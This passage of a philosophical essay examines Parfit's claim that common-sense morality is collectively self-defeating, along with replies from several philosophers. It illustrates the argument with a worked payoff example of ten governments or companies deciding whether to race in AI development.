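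Fullhart argues that only the Act Perspective tells anyone what to do, using the case of a dictatorship that controls 100,000 people with electric bracelets. The bracelets stop working for a few minutes. If every citizen takes theirs off, they can overthrow the regime, but if anyone leaves theirs on, the government will torture and execute those who removed theirs. The citizens have no time to talk. The best pattern of action is for everyone to take off their bracelets, but each citizen can be nearly certain that somebody will lose their nerve, so each should keep the bracelet on. Someone who recommended the best pattern would be like an adviser who ignores half the available information.

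This argument is convincing about the bracelets, but it doesn't vindicate M. Suppose Ruth takes Omar's choice as given, as Fullhart recommends. Whatever he does, she will treat her own daughter if she gives her strong priority, and Omar's son if she gives all children equal weight. Under the Act Perspective, she should decide based on her own choice and its effects, but that doesn't settle how much more her own child should count, which is what Parfit wanted defenders of M to reconsider.

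Fullhart recognises that the defence has limits when the subject is morality. It shows only that self-defeat is no objection to a theory of what a person should do all things considered, and morality in particular may have to succeed collectively. In that case a prisoner may be morally required to stay silent, and whether he has most reason to do so would be a further question. Fullhart adds that if morality is a collective code by definition, our belief that parents should favour their own children may not be a belief about morality at all, and then Parfit's argument wouldn't apply to it.

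The Pattern Perspective still matters for blame. Fullhart borrows a case from the philosopher David Estlund in which two surgeons, Slice and Patch, can save a dying patient only by operating together. Each stays at home with a child who has flu, knowing that the other will too. If Slice turned up without Patch, he would only raise the patient's hopes. But each surgeon would have stayed at home even if the other had gone in, so we can blame each of them for the patient's death. Two governments that each excuse their racing by pointing at the other would be in the same position if each would have raced even if the other had held back.

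### Whether every plausible morality defeats itself

Budolfson objected in 2024 that every plausible morality is sometimes directly collectively self-defeating, so we can't reject M merely because it is. One of his examples is a stampede, in which everyone would be safer if the whole crowd stopped. Anyone who stops alone will be badly hurt without helping anybody, so no sensible morality requires people to do this.

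The case he calls Units of Good is more precise. A thousand people sit in separate booths, and each must choose option A or option B. They all know the results:

| What people choose | Each person who chooses A | Each person who chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A | Gains 99 | |
| Everyone chooses B | | Gains 100 |
| Some choose A and some choose B | Gains 10 | Loses 100,000 |

Budolfson thinks that each person should choose A, whether she cares about herself or about everyone. Choosing B could gain one extra unit, but at an enormous risk. Everyone can see this, and can see that the others see it, so they can all be confident that the others will choose A. They all do as they should, and each gets 99 units when they could have had 100, even though nobody is wicked or misinformed or expects anyone else to be.

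On these figures, he is right about people who care only about themselves. Such a person should choose B only if she is more than 99.9% sure that all 999 others will. Someone who cares equally about all 1,000 people should be much more willing to choose B, because if the others have all chosen it, her choosing A would ruin everyone. She should choose B if there is even a 0.2% chance that all the others will. But if each of the others has just a 1% chance of choosing A, the chance that they all choose B is only about 0.004%. So impartial people should choose A too, unless they are very confident in one another.

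In Budolfson's End of the World case, aliens make every family on Earth choose whether to cooperate. If all families cooperate, the aliens leave and life goes on as before. If even one family refuses, the aliens will destroy the Earth a year later, and during that year the families that cooperated will suffer terribly while those that refused flourish. With a billion families choosing, some are bound to refuse, if only because they expect others to. Budolfson concludes that parents would be wrong to cooperate, since they would be condemning their children to a year of misery for nothing.

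These cases all depend on the fear that others won't cooperate. If a family knew that all the others would cooperate, it would do best for its own children by cooperating too. Such a case is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which joint restraint is best for each party but restraint alone is worst. Trust is enough to get people who follow M out of a trust dilemma. It isn't enough in a Parent's Dilemma, because under M, Ruth should treat her own daughter even if she is certain that Omar will treat the girl too.

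Parfit relied on a similar distinction when he argued that agent-neutral theories can't be directly collectively self-defeating, but Budolfson found a gap in his proof. Parfit had named two conditions and said that a theory is self-defeating when it meets either of them. Agent-neutral theories never meet them, so he concluded that they are never self-defeating. But he had also said that by "when" he didn't mean "only when". His argument is therefore invalid, because a theory could be self-defeating without meeting either condition.

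Parfit could fill the gap by saying "only when", but Budolfson thinks the definition would then miss real cases of self-defeat. To show this, he changes Units of Good so that everyone gets 101 units if exactly one person chooses A. If everyone chooses B, each could have done more good by switching to A, so nobody has followed the impartial theory. Yet each gets 100 units. If they had all chosen A, as Budolfson says the theory directs them to, each would have got only 99.

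This is Parfit's case of the two doctors with a thousand people. He would answer that the impartial theory doesn't prevent the best result, because if one person chose A and the rest chose B, all of them would have followed it. Budolfson objects that a theory has to give guidance before people choose, when they don't yet know which combination of choices will result. He imagines one person choosing between two buttons on behalf of all 1,000. Button A has a 99% chance of giving each of them 99 units, and otherwise gives each 10. Button B has a 1% chance of giving each of them 100 units, and otherwise takes 100,000 from each. The impartial theory clearly implies that she should press A, and Budolfson sees no reason why it should stop giving guidance when the uncertainty comes from other people instead of a machine.

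Parfit doesn't treat every missed opportunity as self-defeat. Suppose water is rising in a mine where ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts, and we don't know which. Closing the first gate saves all ten if they are in one shaft and none if they are in the other. Closing the second gate does the reverse. Closing a third gate saves nine wherever they are. We should close the third because, although we know that one of the others would save all ten, we can't tell which. In Units of Good, by contrast, everyone can tell which option they should all have chosen.

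Budolfson seems to be right about the proof, and that a morality can't guarantee good results even among perfectly moral people. If Parfit's principle is that a morality must always lead its followers to the best result they could reach together, no plausible morality satisfies it, so M's failure doesn't set M apart. But Parfit can use a weaker principle, that a morality must not *forbid* its followers to do what would be better for all their own people. M breaks that principle in a Parent's Dilemma, but impartial theories and Parfit's revised morality don't. Under the revised morality, people must give up priority for their own only when they believe that enough others will do so too, so no family would have to suffer for nothing in the End of the World case. Fullhart doubts that it is easy to say why a collective code should rule out self-defeat that is certain but permit self-defeat that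 is merely possible. One reason might be that people can escape possible self-defeat by coming to trust one another, without changing their morality.

Budolfson also concludes that, when pollution makes everyone worse off, we can't show that a person ought to cut her emissions just by asking what would happen if everybody did as she does. We need some other reason, such as the harm her own emissions do. People who think a government ought not to race can often give such a reason. In the ten-party example, each party that races withholds 9 units from people in other countries, whatever those countries do.

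### Self-defeat as one reason among others

Some philosophers treat self-defeat as a serious but limited objection. Preston-Roedder (2014), in *A Better World*, thinks that it counts against a morality if morality is concerned with the kind of case in which the failure occurs and the theory could be revised to remove the failure, but not otherwise. The fishing village meets both conditions, because morality is largely a system of principles for regulating how people in general behave, and the theory could be revised to require each fisherman to limit his catch if enough others do. Preston-Roedder doesn't insist that M really requires the fishermen to fish without restraint, only that self-defeat counts against M if it does.

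The second condition suggests another answer to Budolfson. Nobody has described a morality that would save the families in the End of the World case without requiring some of them to sacrifice their children uselessly, so the failure there gives us no reason to prefer one morality to another. But in the fishing village we have a better alternative, and M's failure gives us a reason to adopt it.

Preston-Roedder extends the idea to the claim, made by several philosophers, that we have some reason to believe a moral theory if the world would be better if it were true. Thomas Nagel, for example, defended individual rights partly on the ground that having them would give people a valuable status. Although this looks like wishful thinking, it differs from inferring that there is an afterlife because it would be nice to have one, since morality, unlike nature, gives us the aim of making the world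 better, at least in some respects. Preston-Roedder argues that if a theory would frustrate that aim simply by being true, it fails on its own terms, just as M does in Parfit's cases.

Suppose we were always required to do whatever had the best results. A woman who became a musician when she could have done more good as a surgeon would be acting wrongly, and so would almost anyone who chose a career or a hobby for love. People would lose the freedom to shape their own lives without doing wrong. If that freedom is valuable in itself, the truth of the theory would make the world worse in a respect that matters by the theory's own standard. Preston-Roedder thinks this kind of argument works only for principles about right and wrong, which can change what people are free to do. It can't show that pain isn't bad, for example, even if the world might seem better if that were true, because pain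 would still hurt just as much.

Even then, collective self-defeat gives only some reason to reject a theory, and removing one kind of it may do as much damage elsewhere. Fullhart notes that self-defeat could also count against a morality more impartial than M. Such a morality might prevent every Parent's Dilemma and still undermine its own aims by withdrawing moral approval from relationships that people value. A mother might lose something important if morality no longer endorsed her devotion to her own child. It is harder to see what citizens would lose if their government stopped putting them first only in those cases where all citizens end up worse off if every government puts its own first.

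## Parfit's revision and the number who must join

Parfit proposed dropping the priority only in those cases and leaving the rest of common-sense morality, M, as it was. He called the revised morality R. Its first claim, R1, applies to groups whose members will all comply, while R2 and R3 apply to groups in which some members won't.

### When everyone complies and when some don't

Parfit thought a moral theory needs several parts. Ideal act theory covers what the members of a group should all do, assuming they all try and all succeed. Practical act theory covers what each of them should do when he is often unsure what his acts will lead to and knows that some of the others will act wrongly. Further parts deal with people's motives, and with blame and remorse. Parfit put ideal theory first because it settles people's ultimate moral aims, which the other parts adapt to how people really behave.

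Parfit began his revision in ideal theory because M already fails there. The fishermen's children go hungry even when every father does his duty perfectly. According to R1, when M is self-defeating, everyone should ideally do whatever better achieves the aims that M gives to each of them. Ruth and Omar should therefore treat each other's child, the fishermen should all limit their catch, and the ten parties developing AI should all hold back. R1 changes only what Ruth should do, and her aim is still that her own daughter has as little pain as possible.

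R1 no longer applies once someone knows that others won't comply. If two of the ten parties are certain to race, the remaining eight still need to know whether to hold back. Parfit's answer was R2, under which each person should contribute to a shared benefit if he believes that at least *k* people will contribute.

The threshold *k* is the smallest number of contributors at which each contributor's own people do better than if nobody had contributed. There must be such a number in any case of this kind, because someone who contributes alone makes his own people worse off, but everyone's people are better off if everyone contributes.

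### Finding the threshold

In the ten-party example, each party that holds back takes 3.5 units from its own people and gives 1 unit to every party's people, including its own. So if *n* parties hold back, their peoples each get *n* − 3.5 units, and the people of each party that races get *n*.

| Parties that hold back | Result for the people of each party that holds back | Result for the people of each party that races |
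|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0 |
| 1 | −2.5 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 7 |
| 10 | 6.5 | |

If all ten race, everyone gets 0. When three parties hold back, their people end up slightly below 0, and with a fourth they end up slightly above it, so *k* is 4. If each act of restraint gave every people 2 units, two parties would be enough, but if it gave only half a unit, eight would have to join. The less each party can do to lower the shared risk, the more partners it needs before R2 requires anything of it.

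Parfit pointed out that R2 is still needed above the threshold, because even when a scheme benefits each party's own people, concern for them does not give the party enough reason to join. Suppose three parties are already holding back. A fourth would get 0.5 for its people by joining them and 3 by racing, so its people would gain 2.5 more if it raced, however many others hold back. Each cooperating party is still doing what is worse for its own people, and under M it is still acting wrongly. But the four together do better for all their people than they would have done if they had all raced.

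Parfit's second reason for R2 is that those who don't contribute turn their own people into free riders. The racers' people benefit more than the cooperators' people only because each cooperator did what was worse for its own people. When four parties hold back and six race, the racers' people get eight times as much as the cooperators' people. Under R2, each of the six ought to hold back too if it knows about the four. If all six did, everyone would get 6.5.

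Parfit called *k* a plausible threshold but didn't claim to have proved it was the right one. A government might object that it can't ask its citizens to settle for 0.5 units while people in six other countries enjoy 4. For example, it might want to wait until seven parties had joined, so that its people got 3.5. But if every government waited for seven, a group of five or six willing ones would never start, and their people would miss gains they could have had. Parfit's threshold is the lowest at which no cooperating party leaves its people worse off than if everyone had raced.

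### Too few partners, or an uncertain number

Suppose seven of the ten parties will race whatever the others do. If the other three hold back, their peoples get −0.5 each, so R2 doesn't require them to hold back. M still applies, and they should race. Their restraint would give the peoples of the seven racers 3 units each and raise the total across all ten peoples by 19.5 units. R lets parties pass up this large gain for foreigners because it doesn't require any party to accept less for its own people than they would get if everyone raced.

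R2 depends on what each party believes, but Parfit didn't say how sure a party has to be. One government might think there is a 60% chance that exactly three others will hold back and a 40% chance that none will. On balance, it believes that four parties will hold back if it does. But holding back would give its people 0.5 units in the likelier case and −2.5 in the other, an average of −0.7. Another government might think there is a 40% chance that all nine others will hold back and a 60% chance that none will. It doesn't believe that enough parties will hold back, yet holding back would give its people an average of 1.1 units.

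So R2 works badly if "believes" means "thinks more likely than not". A better version might require a party to hold back when its people could expect to do better that way than if everyone raced. In the example, this condition is met when the expected number of others who hold back is more than 2.5. A government especially anxious to avoid the worst outcome could reasonably set a higher threshold.

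Either way, R doesn't guarantee a good result. If every party expects the other nine to race, all ten will race without violating R2, and their expectations will prove correct. But R does change what would solve the problem, because a party that is certain the other nine will hold back must hold back too, whereas under M it should still race. People who accept R are therefore in something like a trust dilemma.

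### Clients, patients and citizens

R3 extends the idea from shared benefits to every special obligation. When M is self-defeating, each person should give no priority to his own children, pupils, clients or fellow citizens if he believes that at least *k* others will do the same. Taken literally, this requires a party in the example to have four partners, although three would bring the total to four. Adams restates the condition as *k* − 1 others, which fits Parfit's definition of *k*.

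In a dilemma between two people, *k* is 2, so each should give up priority only if he expects the other to do the same. Under R3, if one prisoner's lawyer is sure that her colleague will keep his client silent, she should keep her own client silent too, even though he will serve two years and would go free if he confessed. Most clients would dismiss a lawyer who reasoned like this. Parfit could correctly reply that both clients do better with two such lawyers than with two ordinary ones, but a client choosing his own lawyer would still prefer an ordinary one, just as each government's citizens may prefer leaders who race.

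### What love rules out

Saying what parents should do is different from saying that they should be the kind of people who would do it. Parfit imagined two strangers who can't communicate, each with four children in mortal danger. Each can save either one of his own children or three of the other's. If both save one of their own, two children live, whereas six live if both save the other's.

A father who loves his children may find it impossible to let one of them die in order to save three of a stranger's. Parfit thought it better on the whole that parents love their children this much, even though more children die in such cases, which he called "the price they must pay". So in extreme cases parents ought not to be disposed to act on R. But most cases aren't extreme, and parents can love their children and still contribute their share towards clean air.

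R2 might not require anything of these fathers, since each can guess that the other will save a child of his own. But if one of them knew that the stranger was about to save three of his children, and he could save the fourth himself, R would tell him to let that child die and save three of the stranger's. If he couldn't bring himself to do that, few of us would blame him. Parfit held that, for consequentialists, an act can be wrong without deserving blame if it comes from a motive that the person ought to keep. Adams objected that this leaves it unclear what "wrong" means, beyond that another act would have turned out better. A defender of R must answer the same objection about this father.

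Parfit didn't extend the exception to governments. He thought they ought to be able to set aside priority for their own citizens when this would be better for all their citizens. He didn't explain why governments differ from parents, but one reason is fairly obvious. A child needs someone who couldn't bring himself to abandon her. Citizens need hospitals, courts and protection from attack, which officials can provide without feelings so strong that they could never sign a treaty. Accountability to voters is worth having, but it is a real obstacle, because voters may punish a government for accepting a loss that its rivals avoid. Still, voters who understood the situation would want a government capable of such bargains, because they would be among those who gained.

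### Why Parfit stopped short of full impartiality

R is complicated because it changes M only where M is self-defeating. Parfit also described a simpler revision, N, under which everyone should always do what best achieves the M-given aims of everybody. If M gives each parent the aim of caring for her own children, N gives everyone the common aim that parents care for their own children. Ruth should then help Omar look after his son whenever she can do more good that way.

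The three theories have different implications for a party in the ten-party example:

| Others that the party expects to hold back | Under M | Under R | Under N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Race | Race | Hold back |
| 3 to 9 | Race | Hold back | Hold back |

They also differ when only Ruth has medicine to give. Under both M and R she should treat her daughter, but under N she should treat Omar's son, because her dose would do him more good.

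Parfit found N more appealing as a theory, and he considered whether his argument could establish it. He grouped together every situation in which somebody could either promote his own M-given aims or do more to promote other people's, and called this the All-Inclusive Case. If everyone in it puts their own people first, M-given aims are achieved less well overall than if everyone had helped where they could do the most good. So it may seem that M is self-defeating here too, and that we should replace it with N.

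The phrase "on the whole" causes a problem, because N would be better for most people's own people but not for everyone's. Parfit compared this with Kant's question of whether someone could rationally will that nobody ever helps strangers in distress. Most of us couldn't, since we might need help one day, but a few rich and powerful people with bodyguards and personal attendants could.

Suppose one country in the ten-party example is in their position. It is so well protected against accidents that each act of restraint gives its people only half a unit, and it loses 6 units by holding back. If all ten parties hold back, its people get −1, which is worse than the 0 they get when everyone races. But its restraint would give the other nine peoples 9 units in all, which outweighs its own net loss of 5.5, so under N it should hold back. R can't require this, because M isn't self-defeating for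 a group that includes this country. M is still self-defeating for the other nine as a group, and they still need four members to hold back.

We could try to remove such exceptions by making people choose behind a veil of ignorance, as if they didn't know whether they were rich or poor, protected or exposed. Parfit thought this might be a fair requirement on people who were reasoning their way into morality from scratch. But he was addressing people who already believe M, and they can refuse to choose this way. A protected country's leaders know whom they represent, and under M that knowledge matters. Insisting that what counts is how well aims are achieved overall would assume agent-neutrality, which an argument for N has to establish.

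N has its own difficulties. Adams noted that it needs a principle for adding up different people's aims, which Parfit didn't supply, and wondered how oppressive it would be for everyone to share a single purpose. If Omar's son wants swimming lessons and Ruth's daughter needs a tutor, people who accept N need a common scale to compare the two. R doesn't need one, because it applies only where each person's own people do better by the standard that M already provides.

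### Whether the revision is ad hoc

A critic might complain that R is ad hoc, because Parfit found cases that are problems for M and then added clauses that apply to exactly those cases. Hammerton knew of nobody who had made this complaint in print, but thought it serious enough to answer.

He replies that people who accept M already believe in a varied collection of duties, so another small qualification should hardly trouble them. He also appeals to Parfit's claim that M wrongly leaves out the effects of what people do together. If Parfit is right, R corrects a mistake in M and isn't merely a patch. This second reply depends on Parfit's claim, which is doubtful in Ruth and Omar's case.

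A better defence of R is that it applies under a general condition, rather than listing fishermen, lawyers and polluters as exceptions. The condition is that people would do worse by M's standard if they all followed M, and anyone who cares about the aims M gives her has a reason to care about that. A critic who still thinks R too complicated could move to N, but would have to give up special obligations.

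Hammerton was responding to *Non-Compliance Shouldn't Be Better* (Semrau and Forcehimes 2019), which argued for a requirement much like Parfit's, that no acceptable moral theory could give each person more reason to prefer a world in which everyone acts wrongly to one in which everyone acts rightly. The paper's target was agent-relative consequentialism, which says that each person should always bring about the best outcome, but that outcomes can be better relative to one person than to another. This allows a consequentialist to say that I shouldn't kill one innocent person to stop others from killing several, because my killing is worse relative to me. The case of Charlie and Debbie, who would each kill fewer children if they gave their drugs to each other, was meant to show that the theory violates the requirement.

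Hammerton thinks this is Parfit's problem in slightly different words and that it has the same solution. But a consequentialist can't simply adopt R1 and R2 as extra rules, because her theory's only rule is to bring about the best outcome. So Hammerton changes what counts as best. Where following the theory would be worse relative to everyone, he ranks the outcome in which all cooperate as better, for each person, than every outcome in which they don't. Where some people won't cooperate, he ranks being one of at least *k* cooperators above not being one.

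This gives the right instructions, but the rankings are strange. Suppose Ruth and Omar both treat Ruth's daughter. The girl then has no pain, whereas she would have had three days of it if both parents had cooperated. On Hammerton's ranking, the painless outcome is worse relative to Ruth. Similarly, a government would have to rank being one of four cooperators, which gives its people 0.5 units, above racing while the other nine hold back, which gives them 9. Parfit's version seems closer to the truth. Ruth can admit that cheating would have been better for her daughter, and that she had most wanted this, and still think it would have been wrong.

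### Whether R brings M closer to consequentialism

Parfit hoped that R would repair M and also help reconcile it with consequentialism. He described R as consequentialist because he thought it gave everyone common moral aims. He also thought that consequentialists had to move toward M. Outcomes would be worse if everybody always tried to do the most good, so consequentialists should want people to love their children, do their jobs devotedly and feel a strong reluctance to kill or deceive. If both sides revised their views, they might arrive at a single theory, which Parfit called the Unified Theory. He admitted that it would take at least a book to develop. He believed that it might even weaken moral scepticism, since one reason to doubt that any morality is true is that thoughtful people disagree so deeply about morality.

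Gruzalski (1986), in *Parfit's unified theory of morality*, rejected this hope. He argued that amending M as Parfit recommends brings us no nearer to unifying it with consequentialism. He also doubted that M is self-defeating as often as Parfit supposed, since much of M concerns rights or following rules, not achieving aims. And some of the things we owe to our own people are comparative goods, such as a child's place at the top of her class. If every parent helps her own child to come first, the children can't all end up ranked lower than they otherwise would have been.

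In the ten-party example, Parfit is partly right. Once a party expects at least three others to hold back, R requires it to hold back too, which an impartial theory also requires and M forbids. This would greatly change how governments behave. But the parties don't acquire a common aim. A government that follows R holds back because the citizens of all the cooperating countries gain, including its own. If only two others will join, or if it is the well-protected country, it goes back to putting its own citizens first, however much foreigners lose. R also doesn't address the deeper conflicts that Adams described, in which some families gain from partiality and others lose.

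## What ordinary duties to one's own already require

The fishermen in Parfit's village are neighbours who could meet and agree to limit their catches. Most of us would think badly of a man who refused to meet, or who agreed and then broke his word. Several philosophers have therefore replied to Parfit that common-sense morality, M, needs no revision, because people who follow it properly already cooperate, and Parfit partly agreed with them.

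### The joint conditional promise

In *Theories That Are Directly Self-Defeating* (1984), Parfit asked what M would require if the parents in his dilemmas could talk to each other. Each could then promise to stop favouring their own child, on condition that the other promised the same. Suppose Ruth and Omar can talk before they assign their doses of medicine. If Ruth refuses to promise, both will treat their own child, and her daughter will be in pain for five days. If she promises, Omar will treat her daughter, who will be in pain for only three days. Promising is the best thing Ruth can do for her daughter, so under M she ought to promise. She also ought to keep her promises under M, so she must then treat Omar's son.

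It is a little odd that, under M, parents ought to put their own children first if they can't talk to each other, but ought to promise not to if they can. Parfit thought this brings M close to supporting his revised morality, R. But a defender of M could equally conclude that M solves the problem on its own wherever people can talk.

Suppose that each of the ten parties developing AI promises to hold back if all the others promise too. This condition makes the promise work because any one party can prevent the agreement by refusing, so each party that signs raises its own people's result from 0 units to 6.5. The reasoning fails if the condition is looser. If the agreement takes effect once seven parties have signed, the seventh gets 3.5 for its people by signing and 0 by refusing. But a party that expects seven others to sign gets 7 by staying out and only 4.5 by joining, so under M it should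 stay out.

Requiring everyone to sign creates a different problem. Suppose nine governments are ready to sign and the tenth announces that it never will. The nine can abandon the plan, leaving everybody with 0, or go ahead without the tenth and get 5.5 each. If they go ahead, the tenth government's people get 9, 2.5 more than if it had signed. A government that puts its own people first should therefore refuse to sign if it is more than about 72% confident that the others will go ahead anyway. If two or three governments reason like this, the agreement may never start. Ruth and Omar avoid this difficulty because neither can reach an agreement without the other, but ten governments could fail to reach one even if they would all keep their promises.

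### Talking without trusting

Unlike prisoners in separate cells, nations and firms can talk to each other. Governments have embassies and summits, and the heads of AI companies meet at conferences, but they may lack a reason to believe each other.

Parfit's solution depends on people who keep their word even when breaking it would be better for their own. Once Omar has treated Ruth's daughter, Ruth could spare the girl another three days of pain by breaking her promise. If M allowed her to do that for the girl's sake, Omar would have no reason to rely on her, and the promise would be useless to her daughter from the start. So Ruth has to be someone who would keep the promise even though breaking it would be better for her daughter, and Omar has to be able to tell that she is.

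Governments find the second requirement especially hard to meet. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that where no power stands over both parties to enforce an agreement, any reasonable suspicion that the other side will cheat makes it void. Most of us wouldn't go that far, but few people think a government must keep holding back while its rival secretly races. Its duty to hold back depends on whether the rival is keeping the agreement, so a government that can't see what is happening in the rival's laboratories can't tell whether it is still bound.

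How much a government needs to trust the others depends on how much its people stand to gain from joint restraint. In the ten-party example, suppose a government holds back and thinks each of the other nine has the same chance of keeping its word. Its people will do better on average than in an all-out race if that chance is above about 28%. Now suppose there are only two parties, and each party's restraint takes 3.5 units from its own people and gives 2 to each people, including its own. If both hold back, each people gains 0.5. If one holds back and the other cheats, the first party's people lose 1.5, so it needs to be more than 75% confident that the other will hold back. When the loss from being cheated is large compared with the joint gain, two rivals may both want an agreement and still be right not to rely on one.

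Even then, M requires a government to do more than race. If a reliable joint promise would be the best thing it could get for its citizens, it owes them a serious attempt to make one reliable. This may mean letting a rival inspect its work in exchange for the right to inspect the rival's. A government that never proposes talks, or that rejects inspection out of habit, may be failing the people it says it is racing for. Companies may need outside help, since competition law forbids some agreements between rivals.

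If the parties try and fail because they don't trust each other, they should race under both M and R. But under M as Parfit described it, a party that has promised nothing should race even when it expects enough others to hold back, and let its own people enjoy what the others have given up.

### Whether ordinary morality already forbids free riding

Arthur Kuflik thought that Parfit had misdescribed M on this point. As Adams summarises Kuflik's *A Defense of Common-Sense Morality* (1986), M already implies that the fishermen ought to work together to limit their catches if they can. It also implies that once enough of them are doing so, it would be unfair of any fisherman to fish without restraint and make his children free riders.

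The idea that free riding is unfair is older than Parfit's argument. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed in 1955 that when people restrict their own freedom under common rules, those who benefit owe them the same restraint. Robert Nozick objected in 1974 that people can't put us in their debt just by doing us favours we never asked for. In his example, the residents of a neighbourhood each spend one day a year entertaining the rest over a public address system. Someone who has enjoyed listening from his window doesn't obviously have to give up a day when his turn comes.

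Nozick's reply is weaker coming from a government that races while nine others hold back, even though it never asked them to. The neighbour who stays at home doesn't damage anyone else's broadcast, whereas a fisherman who ignores the limit takes fish that the others left to breed. The racer is more like the fisherman. Each of the nine has given up 3.5 units to make everyone safer, and the racer makes all nine peoples less safe than they would otherwise have been.

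According to Adams, Parfit (1986) granted Kuflik's point in *Comments*, and Hammerton calls what Parfit wrote there a significant concession. Parfit therefore can't accuse everyone who believes in special obligations of holding a self-defeating view, because some of them already accept something like R. But his argument still applies to anyone whose morality lacks the rule against free riding. This includes an official who thinks that his duty to his own citizens settles whether to race, however many rivals are holding back. It makes little practical difference whether we tell him to revise his morality or tell him that he has misunderstood it.

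Kuflik's remedy also doesn't cover Parfit's two parents. It depends either on a concerted effort, which requires people to communicate, or on a scheme that others have already joined, and the parents have neither. Suppose Ruth can't contact Omar but happens to know that he will treat her daughter. Under R she must treat his son. It is less clear that she would be treating Omar unfairly, by ordinary standards, if she gave her own daughter the dose, because they have no common practice for her to exploit. Parfit's revision would add something to M here. Such cases are rare, though, and the AI race isn't one, because the parties can talk and each can find out something about what the others are doing.

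According to Hammerton, Lanning Sowden's *Parfit on Self-Interest, Common-Sense Morality and Consequentialism* (1986) and Kieran Setiya's *Parfit on Direct Self-Defeat* (1999), like Kuflik's paper, find rules or assumptions in ordinary morality that prevent self-defeat. Piotr Bołtuć's position is clear from his title, *Why Common Sense Morality Is Not Collectively Self-Defeating* (2007). Hammerton points out that if these critics are right, the complaint that R is ad hoc no longer applies either, because nobody has to add anything to M.

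Adams reports a further objection from Sowden. Asking "What if everybody did the same?" is central to rule utilitarianism, the view that we should follow the rules that would do the most good if people generally followed them. It matters much less to act utilitarianism, under which each person should do as much good as possible while treating other people's behaviour as fixed. Act utilitarianism is clearly a moral theory, so perhaps a moral theory doesn't have to be a code for everyone. Adams thought this might be too quick. Act utilitarianism often recommends something that would be disastrous if everyone did it, such as cutting across a lawn that everybody else avoids. But Parfit could reply that the theory's aim would still be achieved if everyone followed its basic principle, and not just that recommendation. M has no such guarantee unless it includes a rule like Kuflik's.

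### Why governments owe more to their citizens

Whether a duty to compatriots should give way when following it makes everyone worse off depends partly on where the duty comes from. Robert Goodin argued in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988) that it comes from duties we have to everybody. If a hundred bathers rushed into the water to help a swimmer in trouble, they would get in one another's way, so it is better to give the job to a lifeguard. The lifeguard has a special responsibility for the people on her beach, although their lives matter no more than anyone else's. Goodin thought that states divide up responsibility for the world's people in much the same way.

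He also pointed out that governments treat their own citizens worse than foreigners in some respects. A government can tax its citizens, conscript them and take their land to build a road, but it can't do these things to people in another country. This would be strange if the duty to compatriots were simply to care more about them. It makes more sense if a government has the job of looking after a particular group and needs certain powers to do it.

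On Goodin's view, collective self-defeat is a serious fault. Suppose a hospital assigns each patient to a doctor, and the doctors hoard blood for their own patients until more people are dying on every ward. A doctor couldn't defend the hoarding by saying she owed it to her patients. The hospital assigned them to her because it expected this to be better for patients in general, and it would change the arrangement as soon as it found out what was happening. Governments that make all their citizens worse off by racing would be in the same position as the doctors.

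The same reasoning seems to require more restraint than R does. R lets a government race when too few others will hold back, however much foreigners would gain if it held back. But if a government's duty to its own citizens is only a way of organising a duty to everyone, it is hard to see why it should turn down a large gain for foreigners, unless holding back would leave its own citizens with nobody to protect them.

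An obvious difficulty for Goodin's theory is that anyone dividing up the world's people for efficiency would hardly make the poorest governments responsible for the poorest people. Goodin accepted that other states must step in when a state can't look after its own people. But many people also feel that their tie to their compatriots isn't an administrative arrangement, and that it would remain even if a more efficient arrangement were found.

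Thomas Hurka defended that feeling in *The Justification of National Partiality* (1997). A woman loves her husband for the life they have had together as well as for his kindness and humor, which is why she wouldn't happily exchange him for a slightly kinder and funnier stranger. Hurka thought that compatriots can have a similar reason to care specially about one another if they share a history of doing good or suffering together. People who have built up a public health service over several generations have such a history, even though most of them have never met. Their partiality is basic, meaning that it doesn't need to serve everybody's interests to be justified.

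Someone who accepts Hurka's view won't be troubled to hear that national partiality lowers the world's total welfare, because she never thought raising that total was its purpose. But she should be troubled if it makes her compatriots worse off, because her shared history with them gives her reason to care about them. Parfit aimed his argument at people like her, and she can accept R as a revision without giving up anything she values.

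Hurka's kind of partiality also comes in degrees, and the degree affects whether there is a dilemma. In the ten-party example, racing is worth it only if a benefit to a compatriot counts more than 3.6 times as much as the same benefit to a foreigner. A shared history might justify counting compatriots only twice as much, in which case each government ought to hold back whatever the others do. Some shared histories also cross national borders. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign that eradicated smallpox, and by Hurka's reasoning that could give Americans and Russians some reason to care about each other.

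Goodin and Hurka disagree about the source of the duty, but they have little reason to disagree about a race that is worse for every country's citizens. Their difference matters if one country could gain from racing while the others lost more than it gained. Goodin's theory would then count against racing, while Hurka's might permit it, depending on how much extra weight that country's own citizens deserved.

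### What companies owe their shareholders

Parfit's list of the people to whom we have special obligations doesn't include shareholders, though they could perhaps count among "those whom we represent". Even so, a company's obligations to its shareholders are much weaker than a government's obligations to its citizens.

Most citizens never chose their government and can't easily leave it. They pay its taxes, obey its laws and have nobody else to defend them if another country attacks. Shareholders chose to invest, can usually sell their shares when they like and have only put up money. If a company's managers could either spare its shareholders a small loss or save a stranger from a somewhat greater one, few of us would think the managers had to favour the shareholders for the reasons a mother has for favouring her child. The managers may still have to favour them, but the reason would be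 that they agreed to look after the shareholders' money.

Adams makes a related point about lawyers. A lawyer should advance her client's interests largely because she has a more basic duty to keep faith with him, and she must also respect his right to make his own decisions. So a better outcome for her client doesn't necessarily mean that she has better fulfilled her duties. What managers owe investors likewise depends on what they undertook to do, and a company can tell investors from the beginning that it will sometimes put safety before profit. Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation, a form that both OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted, to balance the shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people whom the company's conduct affects. A director of such a company can therefore vote to delay a dangerous product without betraying anyone.

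Shareholders may not want their company to win. A pension fund that owns shares in several rival AI developers gains little when one of them takes customers from another, and its members would suffer in any AI disaster. A manager who says that she has to race for her shareholders' sake may be assuming that they own shares only in her company and care little about their own safety.

We should also be careful about applying Parfit's argument to companies. Suppose two airlines keep cutting their fares to attract each other's passengers, until both make less money than if neither had started. For the shareholders this is a prisoner's dilemma, and if the managers followed Parfit's advice to the parents, they would promise each other to stop. That is price-fixing, which most countries forbid because the passengers would pay for the agreement. So even when competition leaves all the companies' shareholders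 worse off, whether the companies ought to stop competing also depends on how stopping would affect everybody else.

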